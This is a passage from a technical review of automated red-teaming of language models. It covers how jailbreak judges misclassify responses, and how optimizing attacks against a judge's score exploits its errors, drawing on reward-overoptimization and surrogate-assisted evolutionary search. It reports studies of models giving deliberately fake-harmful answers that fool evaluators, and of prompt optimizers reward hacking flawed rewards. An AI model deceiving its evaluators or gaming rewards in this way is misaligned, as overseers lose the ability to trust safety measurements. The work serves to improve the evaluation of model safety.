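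The formula also rewards producing more accepted responses. Even at 5% precision, a behavior with 100 accepted responses is credited with a 99.4% chance of a real success. A search could earn almost full credit for a behavior by producing 100 near-copies of one false success, as long as a few real successes elsewhere kept the pooled precision above zero.

Limbach and colleagues point out that using an estimated precision instead of the true one causes a smaller error in the other direction. The expression is concave in $p$, so the result is slightly too low on average. They don't claim a guaranteed lower bound, since precision can differ between behaviors and errors can be correlated.

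When the judge accepts few responses, a person can label all of them, which avoids these assumptions. The judge accepted 65 responses from the untrained version of their generator against the Circuit Breakers target. After a person read all 65, the attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, which is consistent with a drop from 22 to 7 of the 60 training behaviors. Labeling only the accepted responses still misses any real successes that the judge rejected.

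### Adding more judges

Another obvious remedy is to use several judges and trust them when they agree. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score. If a fraction $p_x$ of the judges accept response $x$, the score is

$$S(x) = 1 + p_x\log_2 p_x + (1-p_x)\log_2(1-p_x)$$

Agreement is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. It was a poor guide to accuracy. On several behaviors, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Their average scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings either.

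They also measured each judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges erred independently, this should have been about the same as its overall accuracy. Three of the four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on these responses. The judges clearly share errors, though some of these could be the labelers' errors, because a wrong human label makes every competent judge look wrong.

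As before, this test included only responses that had passed StrongREJECT, so a judge had already rated even the harmless ones as harmful. On a broader sample, the combination used in *AI Security Leaderboard* kept false successes rare but missed many attacks. An ensemble may therefore work as a strict first filter but help little with the false successes that get through.

Disagreement between judges can also be misleading. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had three frontier models score 112 rounds of conversation on a five-point scale. Pairs of judges gave identical scores in only 41% to 60% of rounds, but most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft. All three judges agreed on each of the four successful attacks. The researchers take this as a sign of high precision on clear cases, but unanimous judges can be wrong, and the study had no human labels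 to check them against.

### Compliance without a useful answer

Human labels can also overstate harm. Schwinn and colleagues rated compliance, not technical accuracy, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. Some of the confirmed 22% may have been useless to an attacker.

Usefulness is hard to check on genuinely dangerous questions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as grade-school math problems. They then attacked the models and marked the answers. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

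$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model didn't refuse. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the math problems right. Under the most damaging attack, its accuracy fell by about 91%, to around 8%. Other attacks barely reduced its accuracy, so the refusal training hadn't removed the model's ability to solve the problems.

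There was no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were. A search that rewards compliance could therefore give two attacks the same score even if one produces good answers and the other nonsense. The experiments show that an attack can make the answer worse while getting past a refusal, but they used math and multiple-choice biology questions, and the loss in quality could differ for other harmful tasks.

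Targets sometimes give worse answers than they are capable of giving. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or harmless in practice. More capable models did this more convincingly, so judges could mistake such answers for successful attacks more often as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues could detect the behavior with probes on the model's internal activations, but a tester with only an interface to the target can't use them.

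A response's style can also change its score. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in different styles and asked people to label them again. The human labels barely changed. But when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, while another judge, LLaMA Guard, missed slightly fewer than before. All four judges tested were slightly more accurate when the responses used bullet points. If style changes a score without changing harm, a search can gain or lose points through style alone.

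All of this evidence concerns judges rather than embedding scores, so the accuracy figures for Mu's six evaluators and for the judges in Schwinn and colleagues' audit don't apply to searches like the one by Lapid and colleagues. Embedding similarity is probably at least as vulnerable to fluent wrong answers.

### Gains that carry over to other judges

If a search only exploits its judge, its gains should mostly disappear under a different kind of test. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found that some gains remain. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write attacks, using rewards from a language-model judge that followed a rubric for each goal. They then gave the model new goals and counted successes with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. These detectors mostly use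 fixed patterns and other programmed rules, so they should make different mistakes from the judge.

On the new goals, where detectors measured success, the average attack success rate rose from 20.87% before training to 29.35% after, a gain of about 8 percentage points. On the training goals, where a larger language model judged success, it rose from 33.89% to 85%, a gain of about 51 points. The goals differ as well as the tests, so part of the gap may arise because unfamiliar goals are harder.

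The 29.35% comes from the generator version that did best in validation, which also relied on a judge. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B as the target, reached 37.8% on the new goals, so choosing by judge score picked the generator that was weaker when measured by the detectors. Success on some new goals also peaked before training ended, which Padmakumar and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training goals.

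The study found few signs of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. There were more in early experiments that used a single garak detector as the reward, so being rigid doesn't make a rule-based check safe to optimize against. The study had no human labels. The detectors can miss attacks that succeed in an unexpected way, and can count a refusal as a successful attack if their rules don't recognize it.

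Limbach and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they scored the same 40 held-out behaviors with two judges, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. Only StrongREJECT supplied the training signal. The table gives the ASR before and after training for five of their eight targets. The last three are versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses.

| Target | StrongREJECT | HarmBench classifier |
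|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.53 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 → 0.45 | 0.33 → 0.53 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.28 → 0.53 |

Across all eight targets, the average gain was 33 percentage points under StrongREJECT and 10 under HarmBench. A ceiling effect explains part of the gap, since some targets already had a HarmBench rate of around 0.9 before training. It can't explain the Circuit Breakers result, where the gain was 47 points under StrongREJECT but only 10 under HarmBench, even though the HarmBench rate had plenty of room to rise. On the two adversarially trained models, nearly all of the StrongREJECT gain also appeared under HarmBench. If HarmBench is accurate, training on the same judge seems to have produced mostly real improvement against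 some targets and much less against another.

The trained generator also did better when judged by human labels. One of the researchers labeled up to 100 accepted responses for each combination of method and target, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. After correction for precision, the trained generator was clearly ahead of the untrained one on all three targets examined, though the correction cut its rate most on Circuit Breakers. The lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because the corrected rate rises with the number of accepted responses, which training increases.

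This is good evidence that optimizing a judge's score can produce better attacks, but the rise in that judge's score is a poor estimate of how much the attacks improved. The 0.8 threshold may also have helped, since Limbach and colleagues chose it to reduce the false positives found by Schwinn and colleagues, who used a cutoff of 0.5.

### Telling real gains from judge exploitation

The missing measurement is the rate of real success among *all* attempts at different points in one search. Suppose that at stage $t$ the judge accepts a share $a_t$ of attempts, with precision $p_t$, and that a share $m_t$ of the rejected attempts are real successes. The true success rate is

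$$q_t = a_t p_t + (1-a_t)m_t$$

A rising ASR per attempt shows only that $a_t$ has risen, which can happen without any increase in real successes. Suppose $a_t$ rises from 10% to 40% and the judge misses no real successes. If precision stays at 60%, real successes rise from 6% of attempts to 24%. If precision falls from 60% to 15%, real successes stay at 6% of attempts, and the entire increase in $a_t$ consists of judge errors.

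A tester could distinguish real gains from exploitation by drawing random attempts from early and late in the search, including rejected ones, and having people label them without seeing the stage or the score. A rise in $q_t$ would indicate a real gain, while a rise in $a_t$ without a rise in $q_t$ would indicate exploitation. Schwinn and colleagues followed human ratings through the search, but neither they nor Limbach and colleagues had human labels for rejected attempts.

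The early and late samples should cover the same behaviors. If a search stops on each behavior at its first accepted attack, later rounds contain only the hard behaviors, and $q_t$ can fall even though the attacks on each behavior are improving. The labels should also record how serious the harm is and, where someone can safely check, whether the answer works. With a yes-or-no label, a generator that has only learned to ask for milder things could appear to be improving.

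## Why does search exploit a proxy's errors, and must true quality fall?

A search that keeps its highest-scoring candidates also keeps many that the judge overrates, because an overestimate raises a score just as real quality does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate the item's value. True quality can keep rising, level off or fall, depending on how large the judge's errors can get and which attacks they favor.

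### Selection when errors are independent of quality

Suppose each candidate's proxy score $P$ is its quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages about 3.55.

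In this setup $Q$ and $E$ have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average half of any score is quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77. When the variances differ, the share changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; p$$

With 10,000 candidates, the expected score is 5.45 and the expected quality is 2.72. The hundredfold increase in search has added 1.90 to the score and 0.95 to quality, so quality rises half as much as the score but never falls. The gap between them has still grown, from 1.77 to 2.72, so a widening gap alone doesn't show that the search is doing harm.

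A noisier judge raises the expected top score but lowers the expected quality of the attack with that score. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 attacks has an expected score of 5.61 but an expected quality of only 1.12. Top scores from two different judges are therefore weak evidence of which search found the better attack.

### When more search stops helping

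An accept/reject judge gives the simplest example of a plateau. More tries raise the chance that the judge accepts something but don't change its precision. In the earlier case, one candidate in 1,000 works and the judge wrongly accepts 0.1% of failures, so half of first acceptances are false. If the search keeps one accepted attack, the reported success rate approaches 100% with more tries. The true success rate is 43% after 1,000 tries and reaches 50% after 10,000, where it stays. A tester who reads every accepted attack can still benefit from more search, because more tries produce more real successes.

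Graded scores can produce a plateau too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$. Suppose the search keeps only candidates with scores of at least $m$, and $m$ is above 1. A candidate of quality $q$ then needs an error of at least $m - q$, which has probability

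$$e^{-\lambda(m-q)} = e^{-\lambda m}\, e^{\lambda q}$$

Raising $m$ reduces every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of qualities among those that pass stays the same. If the average error is 0.2, average quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.81 and stays there, however high the scores go. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

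### When quality falls

A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error are both standard normal, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely, because the probability of large values falls steeply, so high scores nearly always include some real quality.

This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is about $1/x^3$. An error above 10 then occurs about once in 1,000 candidates, whereas a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million, so nearly every candidate that scores 10 has ordinary quality and a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality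 of the selected candidates falls back to the average for unselected candidates as the required score rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection when errors are thick-tailed. If the correlation between score and goal is $\rho$, a search shouldn't select more narrowly than the top fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of candidates. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or roughly the best of seven.

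A judge that scores from 0 to 1 can overestimate by only a limited amount, but true quality can still fall with more search if rare false successes outscore the real ones. Suppose real successes score at most 0.95, and one response in 10,000 is harmless but scores 1.0 because of a quirk of the judge. The highest-scoring response will be one of these false successes about 1% of the time with 100 candidates, and almost always with 50,000.

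Error can also cause a decline without heavy tails, if it mostly favors poor candidates. Kwa and colleagues give a small example. Quality is standard normal, and the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad responses. For those with a quality between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every quality level, so the judge looks unbiased. Yet average quality falls from 0.74 among candidates scoring at least 1 to 0.34 among those scoring at least 3, because most of the high scorers are now mediocre candidates with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say that average quality tends to 0 as the required score rises. It actually creeps back up toward 1, since the better candidates in the middle band need less luck. With independent error it would rise without limit.)

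The generator that seemed to raise its average score against the Circuit Breakers target by using milder requests may be a real example of such a trade-off.

### Three regimes and their remedies

| Regime | Typical cause | Effect of more search | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted gains | Independent error with thin tails | Quality rises by less than the score | Continue while the gain is worth the cost, and discount the score |
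| Plateau | Accept/reject verdicts, or exponential error with bounded quality | The score or success rate rises, but quality doesn't | Spend on a better judge or human labels instead of more queries |
| Decline | Heavy-tailed error, or error that favors poor attacks | Quality falls while the score rises | Go back to earlier candidates and repair or replace the proxy score |

The score rises in all three regimes, so a tester can't tell from the score alone which one applies. A decline in true quality does less harm in red-teaming than in training a model for release, because the search log still holds the earlier, better attacks. A tester can find them by gold-labeling a sample from each stage of the search.

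Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns for *best-of-n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, as the Best-of-N attack does. As $n$ grows, true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove that quality changes direction at most once for any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that, in the judge's ranking, the bottom half of responses are failures, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are real successes, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are fluent fakes, and those above that are real successes again. The judge's top pick from 7 responses is then a real success 92% of the time, from 500 only 6% of the time, and from 100,000 almost always. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction only once from the bottom of the judge's ranking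 to the top, but a judge with several unrelated flaws may not meet that condition.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under certain conditions, no matter how little information about the true goal a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy exists that improves results as long as the optimizer is weak enough. The law doesn't specify how weak the optimizer must be for a given judge, so someone has to measure that.

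### The curves of 2022

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies reward models, which score responses by how much a human would like them. Measuring true quality at many points would have taken too many human labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead of human judgments. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

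This design makes it practical to measure quality thousands of times. But the gold model is closer to a held-out judge than to a gold label, so the experiment can't detect a flaw that the gold model shares with its proxies.

They measured the amount of optimization by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the language model before and after:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

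Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimization. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the optimized model favors responses that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues computed it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold score's gain $R$ closely followed

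$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the data, separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4. This requires $\log n = 5 - 1/n$, so $n$ is just under 148.

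| Candidates ($n$) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Ten candidates already give 83% of the peak gain. Going on to 10,000 loses about a fifth of that gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million. The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants, though. If $b$ is 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak moves from 147 candidates to about 1,400. A stopping rule built on such a curve would need a good estimate of $b$ for the particular judge and target.

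With the same constants, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^3$, or about 20. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, so the larger $d$ doesn't mean that reinforcement learning can safely do ten times as much optimization.

They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open-weight models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports it for best-of-n with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. These problems have known answers, so a flawed gold model can't be the cause of that decline.

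### Why the gold score fell

Independent normal error can't explain these curves, because it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues point this out and attribute most of the decline to optimization pushing responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

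Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-weight reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. If errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, quality shouldn't fall. Quality did fall in the 2022 experiments, so they suspect that the errors depended on it. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the two they tested, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in those two.

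Coste and colleagues also showed that the decline isn't inevitable. They trained five proxy models from different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores for each response. With best-of-n, the gold score then did not decline up to 12,500 candidates, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The method depends on the five models making different mistakes, but the jailbreak judges in Schwinn and colleagues' audit had many mistakes in common.

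### What newer work revises

The 2022 formulas describe how quality changes with the amount of optimization, but not how that depends on the labels behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add this. In their model, quality is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and everything known about it comes from $M$ pairwise comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, the gain in quality is at most

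$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons hold no more information to select on. The ceiling rises very slowly with more labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%, if one ignores $p$.

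They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so only the results for the larger proxies clearly favored the square root.

The general point matters for red-teaming because a judge's information limits how much selection it can support. But the formula is hard to apply to an off-the-shelf language model used as a judge, because such a model learned about harmful content from its general training, so there is no obvious value for $M$.

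Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language-model judges, which are closer to those used in red-teaming. They compared judges that give a verdict immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of stories. But story-writing models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

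Even among reasoning judges, a more accurate judge didn't always train a better writer. A judge that was 79.2% accurate on the fixed set trained a better writer than a later version of itself that was 82.3% accurate. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end.

This is a warning against choosing a judge for a search by its accuracy on a fixed benchmark, but the evidence has a serious weakness. The gold model also gave immediate verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have favored the judges most like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the immediate judges' writer in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories that writer produced at its peak rating began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the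 comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. But in Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, the largest writer peaked at about step 130, the next at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training, after about 460 steps. These results don't directly contradict each other, because steps and divergence are different measures, but the later peaks in smaller writers suggest that a tester who upgrades the attack generator shouldn't assume the old search length is still safe.

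With an immediate judge, weakening the penalty that keeps the writer close to its original behavior raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Moving further from that behavior helped over the whole range tested, so distance alone was a poor warning sign.

### Evolving prompts without a KL divergence

A tester who evolves prompts usually can't draw the 2022 curves, because there is no $d$ for the horizontal axis. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same output, but an evolutionary search like Shelar and Desell's keeps a list of prompts and gives no probability to prompts outside it. The best-of-n formula doesn't apply either, because it assumes independent draws from a fixed source. The figure of 148 candidates therefore has no equivalent in generations or queries. Attack generators that train weights, such as Red-TTT, do have a distribution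 to compare.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares over-optimization through weights, selection and prompts. Wahi points out that capping a prompt's length or the number of edits, unlike limiting divergence, doesn't bound the change in behavior, since one added line can change a model's responses completely and a long addition may do almost nothing.

Even a true divergence wouldn't rank searches by risk. Wahi gives a toy case with five possible outputs, where the average true reward starts at 0.31. If the score overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 with eight candidates and then drives it down toward 0.10. A mathematical stand-in for a prompt, which can shift the outputs only in a limited way, ends with a true reward of 0.60. If the score instead overrates the worst output, which is also the most common, the same limited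 prompt lowers the true reward to 0.04. Limits on a search protect against errors that only a long search would find, but they don't help a red-teamer whose judge overrates something the target does often, such as answering vaguely.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides direct evidence that evolving text can over-optimize. It tested GEPA, an evolutionary method that keeps a pool of instructions for a model and has another language model rewrite them to earn more reward. The three test tasks had deliberately flawed rewards, including a quiz that rewarded a wrong answer whenever the question contained a hint toward it. Proxy reward generally rose while true reward fell. The flaws were planted, and in the main runs the rewriting model was told to look for exploits, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it would happen by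 accident.

Wahi also reports a production case that looks more like a plateau in true quality. A prompt change that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Evolved text has an advantage over trained weights because people can read it. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, instructions that led to frequent exploits usually described the exploit openly, and removing those passages raised the true reward. Reading the instructions and removing such passages could also work for systems like that of Freenor and colleagues, which optimizes the instructions given to an attack-writing model. This would probably work less well on the attack prompts themselves, because they address the target and may exploit the judge without mentioning anything it rewards.

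The selection argument and the three regimes also apply to evolving prompts, because they require only candidates with scores and errors. However, the number of candidates overstates the amount of selection, since near-copies of one parent aren't independent draws. Gao and colleagues also suggest using the proxy score as the horizontal axis. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when they plotted it against KL divergence. A tester evolving prompts could likewise plot human labels against the judge's score within one run. This stops working once most candidates reach the judge's maximum score, because further search can't raise their scores.

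## How does evolutionary computation keep a surrogate's error in check?

Engineers who search on a surrogate expect it to be wrong somewhere, so on-line methods keep checking it against the true fitness function. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) showed on two standard test functions that an evolutionary search converged to the wrong place when the surrogate had a false optimum.

*Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), a patent application for the same method, describes a test on the Ackley function, a bumpy surface with its lowest point at (0, 0). (Lower is better here, the reverse of an attack score.) Jin and Sendhoff trained a small neural network on 600 points from an earlier search, and the network had a false minimum near (1, −4). A search that used only the network settled there, even though the true value at that point is about 8.8, compared with 0 at the real minimum.

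Sparse and badly placed training data caused the false minimum. Adding 150 random points removed it in two dimensions. In twelve dimensions, adding 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones didn't help, even though the network fitted its training data well. Jin (2005) warns in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a false optimum harms a global search more than lower overall accuracy does.

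Attack prompts vary in far more than twelve ways, so no set of labeled examples will cover them all. A judge's scores can match human ratings on a benchmark and still have a false optimum among the odd responses that only a search produces. Averaging several scores of the same response doesn't help, because it reduces random variation but not a consistent mistake.

### Three ways to mix real and estimated fitness

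Jin uses the term *evolution control* for the deliberate use of the true fitness function during a search guided by a surrogate. Researchers use three main strategies for it.

In *pre-selection*, the program creates new candidates, discards those that the surrogate rates poorly, and gives the rest a real evaluation. Only real fitness determines which candidates become parents. If the surrogate overrates a candidate, the program wastes one evaluation, but the candidate doesn't enter the population. The program does lose good candidates that the surrogate underrates. Hao, Zhang and Zhou (2024) point out in *Un-evaluated Solutions May Be Valuable in Expensive Optimization* that pre-selection saves few real evaluations when the program still evaluates a full population in every generation. MAD-MAX similarly discards off-topic prompts before they reach the target, but the surviving prompts get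 a judge's rating instead of a real evaluation.

In *individual-based control*, the program runs a real evaluation on some candidates in each generation, uses the surrogate's estimates for the others, and then selects from all of them. Jin and Sendhoff tried this on the twelve-dimensional Ackley function with 12 new candidates per generation. When the program picked candidates for real evaluation at random, the search converged correctly only if it evaluated at least 9 of the 12. Picking the candidates that the surrogate rated highest worked much better.

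Refitting the network to the new results helped further. With 2 real evaluations per generation, the search reported its best fitness correctly, but it needed about 6 per generation to find a good solution. Similarly, a few human labels per round may be enough to show a red-teamer how good the current attacks really are, but too few to lead the search to better ones.

*Generation-based control* runs several generations on the surrogate alone, then uses the true function for one or more generations and refits the surrogate. It suits engineers who can run many simulations in parallel. If the schedule is fixed and the surrogate has a false global minimum, Jin and Sendhoff advise using the true function in more than half of all generations, so the surrogate saves much less computation. According to Jin, a fixed schedule can also make the search oscillate when the surrogate's errors are large.

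The same survey has a category for searches with no evolution control, where people assume that the surrogate is accurate and never call the true function. Its examples include programs that evolve music using a model as the judge, because a human listener would soon get tired. Most of the attack generators described so far belong in this category, for much the same reason.

Adding some control would not have to be expensive. REPRO keeps the best three prompts from each round, and a person could grade those three responses before the program builds on them. In Red-TTT, grading every fifth round would take 24 labels per behavior, against 120 queries. (Which attacks deserve those labels is the subject of the next section.)

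### Why ranking can matter more than accuracy

Many evolutionary algorithms use fitness only to rank candidates. One is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which samples lists of numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution toward the best-ranked samples. A surrogate that ranks candidates in the same order as the true function leads CMA-ES to the same choices, however wrong the surrogate's values are. *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* (Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) rejects mean squared error as a measure of surrogate quality because it correlates poorly with how well a surrogate selects the right candidates.

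A common alternative is *Kendall's rank correlation*, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its members in the same order and discordant if they don't. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ items, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose a judge and a human have both scored five attacks from 0 to 1:

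| Attack | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The five attacks form ten pairs. The judge ranks A above B, C and D, but the human ranks it below all three. They agree on the order of the other seven pairs, so $\tau = (7-3)/10 = 0.4$.

The judge's typical error (the root mean square of the differences) is 0.30. A second judge that always gave one fifth of the human's rating would have a larger error, 0.41, but a $\tau$ of 1. A search that keeps the top-ranked attack would choose A with the first judge and B, the best attack, with the second.

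This advantage applies only to selection. The second judge could never give a score above 0.2, so a search with a stopping threshold of 0.9 would run until its budget ran out. Red-TTT and similar systems that adjust a model's weights use the size of the scores as well as their order.

Kendall's $\tau$ also counts every pair equally, while a search depends mostly on the top of the ranking. If a judge ranked A to E in the human's order but reversed the worst three, three pairs would again be discordant and $\tau$ would still be 0.4, but a search that keeps the best two attacks would lose nothing. Loshchilov and colleagues allow different weights for different pairs, but set all the weights to 1 in their experiments.

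Five attacks are also too few for a firm conclusion, because a judge that ranked them at random would reach a $\tau$ of 0.4 or more 24% of the time. If people grade on a short scale or give only yes-or-no verdicts, many pairs will be tied, so the tester needs a version of $\tau$ that corrects for ties.

A surrogate can do well on prediction error but not on rank correlation, or the reverse. Han and colleagues compared two surrogates on 29 test functions in 10, 30 and 100 dimensions. One was a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, and the other was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables of data. In 10 dimensions they were almost even on prediction error, with the Gaussian process significantly better on 12 functions and TabPFN on 11. On rank correlation, TabPFN was better on 20 functions and the Gaussian process on 8.

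Ranking fitness values loses information. Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*, fitted a surrogate to ranks instead of values. The resulting algorithm usually beat plain CMA-ES but didn't fully match lq-CMA-ES, which fits its surrogate to the actual values. A tester who plans to refit a judge should therefore collect graded ratings where possible, even if the search uses only their order.

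### How long to rely on a surrogate

A surrogate's accuracy changes as the search moves, so the newer methods measure it repeatedly and adjust how much they use it.

Nikolaus Hansen introduced lq-CMA-ES in 2019. Its surrogate is a linear or quadratic formula that gains terms as data accumulate. In each generation, the program evaluates a few candidates with the true function and compares the surrogate's ranking of recent points with their true ranking. If the correlation between the two rankings is above a preset threshold, the program uses the surrogate to rank the current generation. Otherwise it evaluates more of that generation, adds the results to the surrogate's data and checks again.

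In a sample run on the CMA-ES project's page, this method solved a ten-dimensional problem in 977 generations of 10 candidates each. It used 1,177 real evaluations, or about 1.2 per generation. Evaluating every candidate would have taken 9,770, although a search without a surrogate might have needed a different number of generations.

Loshchilov and colleagues use a measured error to set the number of generations before the next real evaluation. Their method, s\*ACM-ES, works as follows:

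1. Fit a surrogate to all the real evaluations so far.
2. Run $\hat n$ generations on the surrogate alone.
3. Run one generation on the true function.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on these new points, as the share of pairs that it puts in the wrong order.
5. Set a new $\hat n$ from the error, add the new points to the data, and repeat.

The formula for the fifth step is

$$\hat n = \left\lfloor \frac{\theta - \text{Err}}{\theta}\; n_{\max} \right\rfloor$$

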